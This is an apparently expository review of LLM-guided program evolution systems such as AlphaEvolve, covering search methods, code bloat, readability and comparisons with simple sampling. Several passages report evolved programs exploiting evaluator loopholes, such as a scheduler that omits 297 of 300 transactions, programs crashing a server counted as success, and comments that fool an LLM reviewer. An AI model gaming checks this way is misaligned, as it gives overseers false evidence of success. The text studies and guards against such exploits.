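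AlphaEvolve's results got worse when researchers left out the background information, used only a small LLM, or showed the LLM the same starting program every time. They tested this on only two kinds of problem, with three runs of each.

### Evolving programs that search

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reports both failures and successes. It also explains why to search through programs when the goal is a mathematical object.

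One example is the problem of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. Adding and removing links one at a time takes very little compute, but this simple search can get stuck at any of a huge number of irregular networks that no single change improves. A short program can describe the best network, which is highly regular, but probably not most of the irregular ones. Searching through programs may therefore avoid many local optima, and it can need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

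An LLM call is still much slower than adding a link, so in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each evolved program is a search method. It runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. One LLM call can lead to millions of quick trials.

Each program starts from the best object found so far, so the task changes during the run. Programs that search broadly do well early on, while later ones succeed by making fine adjustments. Several programs in sequence often produce the final object, and the last of them might achieve little starting from scratch.

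In a second mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for problems of every size. This produced a result on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps round at p, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set no larger than

```
(1/4)p³ + (7/8)p² − 1/8
```

This construction works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, it gives 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the improvement is in the remaining terms. Google's Deep Think system then proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

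People contributed a good deal to these results. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible, and then it found constructions of that size. Specialists in a problem always got better results than other users. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They doubted it was the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

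Like Thompson with his circuits, Georgiev and colleagues found that a search sometimes does better when the score gives credit for small improvements. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs because it rewarded near misses. AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when they could not find a smooth score like this. An LLM can make larger changes to a program than random mutation can, but selection still needs a way to measure which changes bring the program closer to a solution.

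Runs that used only expensive LLMs sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas were worse on average but more varied. On one easy problem, running the cheapest model many times was the most economical way to beat the published record, and it cost a few dollars in total.

### The records and the systems in late 2026

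Other researchers soon improved some of the records in the first AlphaEvolve paper, as Georgiev and colleagues noted in 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and the Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced its general release on Google Cloud after a private preview.

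Newer systems replace the single request to an LLM with an agent, an LLM that can run code and correct its own mistakes before it submits a program. Ishibashi and colleagues built one called Vesper and tested it on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. The best packing found by people scored 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve's scored 2.6358. Vesper reached 2.63599 after about 450 programs. With the same LLM reading and writing the same amount of text, OpenEvolve tried about 1,500 programs and reached 2.541. These figures come from two runs of each system on one problem.

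*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the islands and MAP-Elites but put a permanent agent in charge of each island. On a standard set of 20 test cases for FunSearch's bin-packing problem, the usual simple rule uses 5.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule uses 5.3% more. The new system's rules averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% more, depending on the LLM. When the agents could not run experiments but nothing else changed, the average rose to between 5.1% and 5.6%.

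One agent's first submission shows why the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 practice sequences of items, measured where the usual rule wasted space and found that 58% of the waste was in gaps too small for any item to fill. It then wrote a rule that avoided leaving such gaps, tuned it on the practice sequences and submitted it. Selection still decided what to keep, but the variation was no longer blind because the agent based it on these measurements.

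### Exploits that users had to discover for themselves

Islands, MAP-Elites and testing on held-out data came from earlier work, but each new problem needs its own reliable evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which programs exploited loopholes in the scoring. For instance, some evaluators checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere, so a program could pass while violating the condition between those points.

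*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Before each run, a "critique agent" checked the set-up for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. It caught many of them, but exploits were still common. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one exploit, a program changed what counted as the length of a list.

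This is better evidence that exploits are common than the collections of anecdotes, because it comes from ordinary use over a fixed period rather than from stories people chose to submit. It still doesn't give a rate, because Bäuerle and colleagues did not count the exploits. The critique agent may also have missed some, since it looked for known patterns and a search can find new ones.

The mathematicians learned to start with short trial runs, look for suspicious results, and correct the evaluator before starting a long run. They mostly looked at the scores and pictures of the mathematical objects instead of reading the programs, because the programs could be thousands of lines long. Some added a second score that counted violations. Researchers had been doing much the same since Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking, but the mathematicians still had to find the gaps in their own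 evaluators.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activity. A run of about 2,500 candidates reduced the error on test data from 3.53% to 2.53%. The result was about as good as the probes the researchers had designed themselves, but the gain was smaller than expected from the scores during the search.

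Random variation in the scores was one reason. Training the same probe twice gives slightly different results, and a search that keeps the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose that 2,500 programs are equally good, and that each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If each program's score is an average over k independent tests, the highest score will be too high by about

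```
3.5 × σ / √k
```

The winning program looks better than it is by 3.5 standard deviations when each program is tested once, and by 0.7 when each is tested 25 times. Kramár and colleagues trained each candidate several times to reduce this error, and they advise others to track some measurements that the search does not optimize.

Late in the run, the best programs began to contain comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspected that the cause was one of their prompts, which had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. In another project, their evaluator counted a missing answer as a success, so some candidates scored well by crashing the server that was supposed to answer. Counting missing answers as failures largely solved the problem. Many years earlier, GenProg had benefited from a missing file in the same way.

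### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

Vesper deals with exploits after they appear. Once a program has its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it really solves the problem. A program that the agent flags cannot become a parent, so the exploit cannot spread through its descendants.

The second agent flagged 8% of the programs written by the stronger of two LLMs in one set-up and 17% in another, but none of those written by the weaker LLM. Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only two models on one problem. The second agent also ran on the weaker LLM, so it might have missed exploits written by that same LLM. However, the scores support a difference between the two. Without the second agent, the stronger LLM's programs reached scores above 10 billion, while the weaker LLM's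 never exceeded a plausible value.

A much simpler check would have caught those scores. Circles that fit inside the square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, and it follows that the radii of 26 circles cannot add up to more than

```
√(26/π) ≈ 2.88
```

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 when they reported the runs without the second agent. These runs found valid packings at least as good as those from the runs with it. They credit the second agent with improving the stronger LLM's search, but the best scores do not show this. The islands and the 30% of parents drawn from lower-scoring programs may have limited the damage. The second agent also used part of the budget, so the search could try fewer programs.

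A simple ceiling on scores cannot catch an exploit with a believable score, so a second agent may be more useful on other problems. But that agent becomes part of the selection process, and programs that fool it will survive. Ofria's test environment failed for this reason, and in ACES misleading comments were enough to fool an LLM that read the code.

Agents that run their own experiments could also learn about the evaluator's hidden data. AgenticEvolve keeps the evaluator and its data out of the agents' working folder. It also withholds anything a program prints during its official test and most of the text of error messages, since a program could use either to send the hidden data back to the agent. Peng and colleagues added these limits on feedback after the bin-packing runs, but they checked the records of those runs and found no sign that an agent had reached the hidden data.

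### Diversity runs out again

Islands and MAP-Elites are supposed to stop a population from settling too early on one kind of program. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) found that LLM-guided searches still settle too early. Across 12 simple versions of the loop, each run on five tasks, new programs on average became more alike as a run went on. One likely reason is that each prompt contains earlier successes, which encourage the LLM to write similar programs.

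Trying to preserve variety did not reliably improve scores. OpenEvolve and two other systems designed to do this produced more varied programs on most of the tasks, but they often scored lower than the simple versions. Rejecting programs that resembled existing ones rarely helped. On the circle problem, the average best score was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one, although the results varied so much that the filters may not have caused the drop.

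These filters compared the text of programs, whereas novelty search in the maze had compared the robots' behaviour. Two programs can use different code to place the circles in the same way, and a filter that compares only code will count them as different ideas. Program length and code complexity, the features mentioned for AlphaEvolve's database, have the same weakness. If the database keeps the best program of each length, those programs could still all use the same method.

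## Code length and readability when a language model writes the changes

Programs that an LLM rewrites repeatedly tend to get longer, much as trees did under random crossover. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) studied this in programs from a set of LLM-guided searches. They counted each program's tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets) and measured how deeply its parts were nested and how many separate routes execution could take through it. The searches used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on three tasks: minimising unknown mathematical functions, packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding short routes through a set of cities.

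The main system, LLaMEA, keeps one program at a time and asks an LLM to improve it. The programs' token counts rose over its runs, most clearly with GPT-4o. More complex code tended to score higher on the first two tasks and lower on the routing task. Even within the function minimisation task, deeper nesting was associated with better scores for GPT-4-Turbo but worse scores for GPT-4o.

A positive link between code length and score doesn't show that the added code helped, because later programs in a successful search are usually both longer and better. Length and score would rise together even if the extra code did nothing. The routing task is more informative. One version of LLaMEA came close to the best possible result within 20 programs and did not improve after that. For a second system, Evolution of Heuristics, no measure of complexity was strongly linked to the score. Code on this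 task still became more complex as the search went on, which looks like bloat.

Programs don't always grow, though. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected 121 runs from four systems and five LLMs. Each run lasted 100 iterations, which is short by the standards of genetic programming. On six mathematical problems, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On ten programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, the typical length hardly changed.

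### A limit on length

In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a search controls code length. They used an LLM to improve genetic programming's selection operator, which decides which programs become parents. To score a candidate operator, they ran a small genetic programming search with it on each of four data sets and measured how well the resulting formulas predicted data held back from training. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. Each run of the LLM search kept 20 operators and lasted 20 generations.

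To control length, the prompt to the LLM specifies a maximum of 30 lines per operator, and which operators survive selection depends on both score and length. An operator loses points for every other operator that scores at least as well and is the same length or shorter, and it loses more if the two have similar code.

Suppose operators A and B both score 0.84, but A has 43 lines and B has 80. If their similarity is 0.7, B loses 0.7 points because of A. If no other operator is both as short and as good as a 20-line operator that scores only 0.60, that operator loses nothing, so it ranks ahead of B. Older methods that treated size as a second objective protected short, poor programs in the same way.

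The table compares versions that differ in length control and in whether the prompt included expert advice about what makes a good selection operator. It gives the median of three runs for the best operator found, except in the fourth row, where only one run finished within 24 hours. Line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

| LLM | Expert advice | Length control | Score | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
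| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | Yes | 0.84 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | No | 0.84 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | Yes | 0.75 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | No | 0.75 | 222 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | Yes | 0.85 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | No | 0.85 | 124 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | 0.81 | 36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | No | 0.80 | 211 |

Without length control, the code was between about two and six times as long and scored no better, which is bloat in the strict sense. LLM providers charge by the token, so a longer program costs more when the LLM writes it and again each time it appears in a prompt as a parent. Zhang and colleagues found that the searches without length control used many more tokens.

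The experiment doesn't show which part of the control kept the programs shorter. The LLM often exceeded the 30-line limit, and the best operators were longer than that in every row, so the request was not enough by itself. The controlled versions also let old and new operators compete, whereas the uncontrolled versions replaced each generation with the next and kept only the best operator. This change in selection may explain some of the difference in length. Expert advice also kept the uncontrolled programs shorter, perhaps because an LLM given clearer guidance has less reason to add features speculatively.

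### Which causes remain

Most classical theories of bloat depend on random cuts, and an LLM that reads the code before changing it does not cut at random. Three other possible causes remain: LLMs may tend to write long code, long programs in the prompt may lead them to write more of it, and most evaluators do not penalize length.

The equation for the average size of trees assumed that crossover neither lengthens nor shortens programs on average. For an LLM, it needs a second term:

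```
expected change in average length
    =  Cov(length, fitness) / f̄
     + average of (child's length − parent's length)
```

The first term is again the effect of selection, where f̄ is average fitness. The second is the effect of the LLM, averaged over the selected parents. If four programs of 40, 60, 80 and 100 lines have equal scores, the covariance is zero, so trees would not be expected to grow. But if the LLM adds five lines to every program it rewrites, the average length rises from 70 to 75 lines in one generation and continues to rise by five lines per generation.

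The parsimony penalty that exactly stopped growth in trees makes only the first term zero. To stop growth when an LLM writes the changes, the penalty would have to be larger, so that selection favoured short programs strongly enough to cancel the LLM's additions. Asking for short code in the prompt acts directly on the second term. Zhang and colleagues did both, which may be why their control worked with an LLM that disregarded the limit.

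Some evidence suggests that the second term can be positive without competition between programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of LLM-written code, describes a benchmark called SlopCodeBench in which agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. The code became wordier and its structure deteriorated in most cases. Telling the agents to write good code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline.

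Training may be partly responsible. According to the review, one group found that when developers train LLMs on human preferences, much of the improvement in ratings comes from longer answers. Another found that a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Neither group studied code quality, and *Beyond Passing Tests* reports no direct measurement of whether models that reason at greater length also write longer programs.

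The examples in the prompt also seem to affect code length. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) had an LLM analyze scheduling rules that genetic programming had already evolved and then write the starting population for a new search. Before that search had selected anything, the LLM's rules were longer and used more variables than the usual random ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra length came from the elaborate examples the LLM had built on.

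But repeated rewriting does not always make programs grow. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked an LLM to change a small program 300 times in a row. The program steered an agent around a grid, and the researchers accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. A typical chain of changes visited only about ten different program structures, whereas random mutation visited 143. The researchers studied variety, not length, but a chain that keeps returning to the same few structures cannot keep growing.

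The two results may differ because the agents in SlopCodeBench had to extend their code, while most of Gurkan and colleagues' prompts asked only for a modified program. Most evolutionary systems ask the LLM to improve a program, which probably invites more additions than asking for a small change. Gurkan and colleagues also used a tiny programming language, and with some prompts and models, new structures kept appearing throughout.

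The available data therefore show that programs still grow unnecessarily when random crossover is removed, and that penalizing length while also asking for short code can prevent most of this growth. They do not show how much of the growth comes from selection and how much from the LLM. Pelleriti and colleagues saved the code, score and parent of every program, so someone could calculate both amounts from their records.

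### Two programs that people could read

Supporters of LLM-guided search often argue that its results are easier to understand than older evolved programs or neural networks. The LLM writes ordinary code, divided into functions, with meaningful names and comments. The evidence for the supporters' claim is strongest when the programs are short.

In FunSearch's work on cap sets, for example, one program built a large set of points in 12 dimensions, from which mathematicians can construct large cap sets. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. Nobody had set up FunSearch to look for this symmetry. The researchers then searched only for sets that had it, which let them handle much larger cases and find a better lower bound on how quickly cap sets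 grow.

The other example is AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

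```
−(c + m + c/m + m/c)
```

and the highest score wins. A machine on which the job needs half of each scores −3. One on which it needs 20% of the processor and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, because the two ratios add up to more when the shares are unequal. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors stand idle, or the reverse, and an engineer can see the reason for that at once.

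The first two terms are harder to explain. They favour machines with plenty of room, so a machine on which the job needs only 20% of the free CPU and memory beats both of the others, with a score of −2.4. The usual simple packing rule looks for a tight fit instead. Nothing in the code explains why preferring roomy machines should help, or why all four terms should have equal weight. The evidence for these choices is that the rule did well on Google's own jobs, so an engineer who wanted to use it elsewhere would have to test it again.

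### When names and explanations are wrong

Even this short rule has misleading names. The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, but a residual is what remains, and these variables hold what the job would use. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule prefers machines with little left over, when it does the opposite. A careful reader can catch the mistake because the formulas that define the variables are on the lines just above, but in a program of several hundred lines they might be far away.

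Comments, which misled the labeller in ACES, are even less reliable because they don't affect what a program does. Selection based only on running the code therefore never removes a false comment.

An LLM can also write a separate explanation after the search. Xu and colleagues did this for large trees that schedule factory jobs, and they print a sample explanation written by ChatGPT 4.0. It sensibly groups the variables into queue lengths, waiting times, due dates and priorities. But its example of a rule based on due dates contains no variable for due dates or for slack, the time a job has to spare. Another formula in the sample subtracts a queue's length from itself, which always gives zero, and the explanation doesn't mention this.

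A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the sample still shows why an explanation needs checking against the code. The trees that most need explaining are also the hardest to check. The experiments in *EvoSpeak* measured how good the schedules were, not whether anyone understood the rules better. With the LLM's starting rules, genetic programming did significantly better in three of six single-goal tests and about equally well in the others.

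### Predictions from the source code

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) tested readability more strictly. They evolved controllers that divide a 5G transmitter's capacity between a customer with a guaranteed speed and everyone else. If that customer's signal is too weak to reach the guaranteed speed even with all the capacity, the controller should give most of the customer's share to the others.

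The best controller was 98 lines of Python. It keeps a running average of signal quality, made up of 30% of the newest reading and 70% of the old average. It gives up the capacity when this average is below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings are below 6. If the signal drops from a steady 15 to a steady 5, the average after k low readings is

```
5 + 10 × 0.7ᵏ
```

This is about 6.7 after five readings and 6.2 after six, so the controller should react on the sixth. It did so when Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari ran it. They also correctly predicted that it would restore the customer's capacity on the first good reading.

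Reading the code also exposed faults. A controller evolved with a different LLM never gave up any capacity, because one line overwrote its record of the decision at every step. The score had shown only that this controller was poor. In another controller, a constant was about five times too large, and correcting it alone raised the controller's worst score in 16 simulated tests from 0.32 to 0.73.

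The evolved controller was readable and performed nearly as well as a neural network trained on the same simulator. In the weak-signal test on real radio equipment, it gave the other users 228.6 megabits per second, compared with 235.6 for the neural network and 158.2 for the best fixed division. Each figure comes from a single run of about two minutes.

The only people who read the code were the researchers, who had built the simulator and so knew what the oversized constant should have been. In a further test, they made the simulated radio link 10% less efficient than a controller assumed, then repaired the controller by changing one line, which reduced the share of missed speed targets from 79.9% to 2.2%. But they knew where to look because they had introduced the error, whereas a network operator with an unexplained fault would not.

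The experiments also gave weak evidence that long code hinders the search itself. A 40-line starting program with a score of 0.20 evolved to an average of 0.56, while a 134-line one that started at 0.30 reached only 0.39. The two programs also differed in structure and built-in knowledge, so length may not have been the reason.

### Following a whole search

To learn where a program came from, a researcher also has to read its ancestors. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, this line of descent was usually short, with a median of six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems, though longer searches may have longer lines of descent. The changes were not always orderly, since about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.

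An LLM can help sort these changes. Pelleriti and colleagues had an LLM label every edit with one or more of nine types, such as bug fixes or tuning constants. A person who labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the LLM's answers chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of them. This comparison is a useful check on an LLM's description of code, though a label such as "tuning" doesn't explain why the change helped.

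*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people could follow a search. Eight engineers and graduate students were first shown a finished run of 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve's standard display. All eight could read code well, but the display overwhelmed many of them. One said "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand" the run. Two found the short descriptions of what each change was meant to do most useful. An experienced user on the research team had made a habit of pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

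Their own tool, EvoMaestro, displays the whole population as a tree, has a chat assistant that explains code, and lets people suggest changes or combine programs during a run. By default, it measures how similar two programs are by comparing the LLM's descriptions of its reasoning and changes. This makes the display easier to understand, but if a description doesn't match the code, the program will appear near programs it doesn't resemble. Users can switch to comparing the code itself.

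Twelve people then used both displays. On average, they rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the older display, and they reported less mental effort with EvoMaestro. The chat assistant received the highest rating of any feature. The participants had to pick out promising programs and describe their strategies, but the comparison uses their ratings of their own understanding, not the accuracy of their descriptions. Liang and colleagues warn that the LLM's explanations may be plausible but wrong. A fluent explanation could raise people's ratings without making their understanding more accurate.

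In a longer demonstration, one of the researchers spent about 16 hours over a week guiding a search for ways to route traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed, and told the LLM to keep searching until the time ran out. The best score then rose from about 44,000 to 44,500, and reached 45,800 after further work. There was no unguided run for comparison, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. He also spotted the unused time in a record of running times, which he could have read without understanding the algorithm.

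The research lacks a test of understanding that has right answers and uses readers who did not build the system. These readers could predict what an evolved program will do with new inputs, find a planted fault, or adapt the program to a changed task. Giving some readers the original comments, some an LLM's explanation and some only the code would show whether the comments and explanations help or mislead. A simplified program tree and a program written by a person for the same task would serve as comparisons. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari's question about when the controller will give up its capacity would suit such a test, because anyone can check the answer by running the program.

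## Does the evolutionary loop add anything? Tests of 2025 and 2026

A search can set a record even if its evolutionary loop contributes very little. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) started with a simple numerical solver that already beat ten published circle-packing records. An LLM then made 14 attempts to improve the program, which raised the total score by about 1%. The LLM costs were $27.72.

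Measuring what the loop contributes requires comparing it with a simpler method. The usual choice is independent sampling, in which an LLM writes many programs from the task description alone and the best is kept. Comparing against it shows whether building on earlier programs helps at all. Greedy search, which always edits the best program found so far, is a stricter comparison because it builds on earlier programs without keeping a population. Comparing against it shows whether islands, archives and other ways of keeping a search diverse are worth having.

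### How much variety an LLM supplies

An archive can preserve variety only if the LLM supplies some. Gurkan and colleagues used their chains of 300 changes, in which they accepted every valid program, to measure how much it supplies. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures. To find a program's structure, they replaced every action, direction and test with a placeholder, so two programs that differ only in whether the agent turns left or right have the same structure.

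The researchers tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. The LLM produced fewer than 20 different structures in 87% of the chains, so more than 93% of its changes in those chains led back to a structure it had already used. Random mutation produced about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain. Some LLM chains ended up alternating between two programs. Each prompt contained only the current program, so the LLM had no record of the earlier ones.

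The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When told to make "exploratory modifications", the LLM produced on average 269 programs and 140 structures, about as many as random mutation. When told to make "a small mutation", it produced on average 52 programs but only 1.7 structures. These averages come from 30 chains each, so the difference is not due to chance. The effect of the wording is hard to predict, though, because instructions that seemed to mean the same thing often gave very different results.

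Variety differed as much between models as between prompt wordings. Of the seven set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variety, with six programs that all had the same structure in one chain. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced the most, with up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. Each model was run only once per prompt, on four prompts, so the ranking of models is less certain than the effect of wording.

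The experiment used one very small language, and Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, so they could not tell whether programs with the same structure behaved differently. Random mutation's variety is not necessarily useful, since most random changes do not improve a program. A real search also gives the LLM different parents, often with their scores, which may push it out of these cycles. The chains show that an LLM can supply very little structural variety, but not whether this harms a search.

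### Sampling on the same budget

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared the open-source evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling, one of the simpler methods, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method showed the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that had run without error, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

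On ten optimisation tasks from a programming benchmark, where each method wrote 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Sampling did worse in ten machine learning competitions, matching or beating AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two. The method that showed the model earlier programs matched or beat AIDE in six. Showing earlier programs apparently helped, even though the method did not select them by score.

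Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so chance may have decided some of the results. They found that the prompt and the formulation of the problem had larger effects than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods had improved an earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

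### Why one proposal costs six samples

Most studies compare methods by the number of programs that the LLM proposes, but some proposals use more tokens than others. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used the records of 600 runs to count the tokens that the LLM had read and written. The runs covered five tasks and three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each system on each task. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 independent samples per task. All the runs and samples used GPT-5 mini.

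On average, an evolutionary proposal cost 5.7 times as much as an independent sample. A sampling prompt contains only the task description, while an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to be edited and several earlier ones. These additions grow during a run. The evolutionary systems also made extra LLM calls, some to retry failed attempts and some to adjust their own strategy.

The Heilbronn problem shows how much this matters. It asks for points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. An AdaEvolve proposal cost about 34,100 tokens here, and an independent sample about 4,100. The cost of all 8,000 samples would therefore pay for

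```
8,000 × 4,100 / 34,100 ≈ 960 proposals
```

When both methods could try the same number of programs, AdaEvolve's best score was 32% higher than sampling's. With equal tokens, which let sampling try about eight times as many programs, AdaEvolve still led by 23%.

The other four tasks showed little advantage to begin with. The table gives the range across the three evolutionary systems after the researchers removed programs that had exploited the evaluators.

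| Task | Evolution's lead with equal proposals | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling LLM servers | 0% | 0% |

With equal tokens, evolution therefore beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and system, and sampling was slightly ahead in another. But a few per cent can matter to someone trying to set a record. AlphaEvolve's circle packing improved on the best human one by only 0.07%, far less than evolution's lead over sampling on the same task.

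Oved and colleagues also point out that their comparison favours sampling, because it had to stop when the 8,000 samples ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary programs. By then, doubling the number of samples improved sampling's best score by less than 4% on every task and not at all on circle packing, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. The researchers therefore treat evolution's measured advantages as minimums.

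The choice of LLM may matter even more. When the three planning and scheduling tasks were repeated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead with equal tokens was 30%. With GPT-5 mini, its average lead on the same tasks was about 2%, calculated from the study's figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks, but the Gemini results show that evolution can help on tasks besides the Heilbronn problem.

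### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

Before the researchers checked the programs, the largest advantage in the study was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample. A companion paper, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, explains how it did this. The evaluator rewards schedules that finish quickly:

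```
score = 1,000,000 / (1 + time taken)
```

The test had three workloads of 100 transactions each. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 297. It took 46 units of time and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 took 227 and scored 4,386. The evaluator checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order, but not that the schedule included every transaction.

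When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300 transactions, AdaEvolve's lead with equal tokens fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, because its best program had left out about 45 transactions. EvoX's stayed at 1.04. The apparent ranking of the three systems on this task had therefore come almost entirely from omitted transactions.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this exploit, so a study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. More runs make finding an exploit more likely, and if only the best result is kept, the comparison will then be based on the exploit's score. Selection also spread the exploit within a run, as in the older systems. In the worst case, copies of it held the top 69 places, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

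The best of the LLM's 8,000 independent samples was not an exploit. Repeated editing may make exploits easier to reach, but two runs are too few to establish this. Evaluators on two other tasks had similar gaps: one accepted LLM servers that answered only 2% of requests, and the other accepted data transfers that misreported their own price. On Heilbronn and circle packing, the evaluators checked the finished arrangement, and the researchers found no exploits. The largest remaining advantage was therefore on a task with a sound evaluator.

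### Tasks where building on earlier programs helps

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested inheritance separately from everything else in an evolutionary system. An LLM revised a prompt or a short program after seeing some of the cases it had got wrong. In one version the LLM always edited the best candidate so far, and in the other it always edited the original. Both versions could test the same number of candidates. Yang and Shi registered their hypotheses before each batch of experiments and made a total of 1,750 runs.

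On the seven main tasks, keeping the best candidate raised average accuracy on new cases from about 67% to 91%. The advantage remained when the version that started again received a summary of every error in each round. But keeping the best candidate brought almost no gain on two tasks the LLM could already do well without feedback, such as converting dates to a standard format.

One task, sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories, shows what the LLM gained from inheritance. The LLM had to write instructions for the sorting, but it could learn the category names only from its errors, which it saw four at a time. When it started over each time, it saw the same four errors and never learned more than four names. When it kept its best instructions, it solved those cases, saw new errors, and collected 11.7 names on average. Accuracy was 86%, compared with 32% when it started over.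 After a first version of the experiment went badly, Yang and Shi had added a sentence to the prompt in both conditions telling the LLM to copy useful facts into the instructions.

Yang and Shi built most of these tasks by withholding rules that the LLM could discover only gradually, so the design favours inheritance. On two tasks from public benchmarks, the average gain was 9 percentage points without the extra sentence. The experiment supports inheritance but did not test populations, since the LLM kept only one candidate at a time.

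Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found a similar advantage for evolution with their 5G controllers. They used a harder simulation in which several customers with guaranteed speeds competed for the same capacity. A score of 0% matched a baseline controller, and 100% matched a reference controller that knew the true state of every channel. On signals the search had not used, independent sampling averaged 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution from a given starting program 51.0%.

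Each method had the same number of proposals, so evolution probably used more tokens. The evolving controllers also came with a report of how often each customer's speed fell below the guarantee, and independent sampling had no such report. That information, more than selection itself, may explain part of the difference. The starting program added more information. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that sampling is enough.

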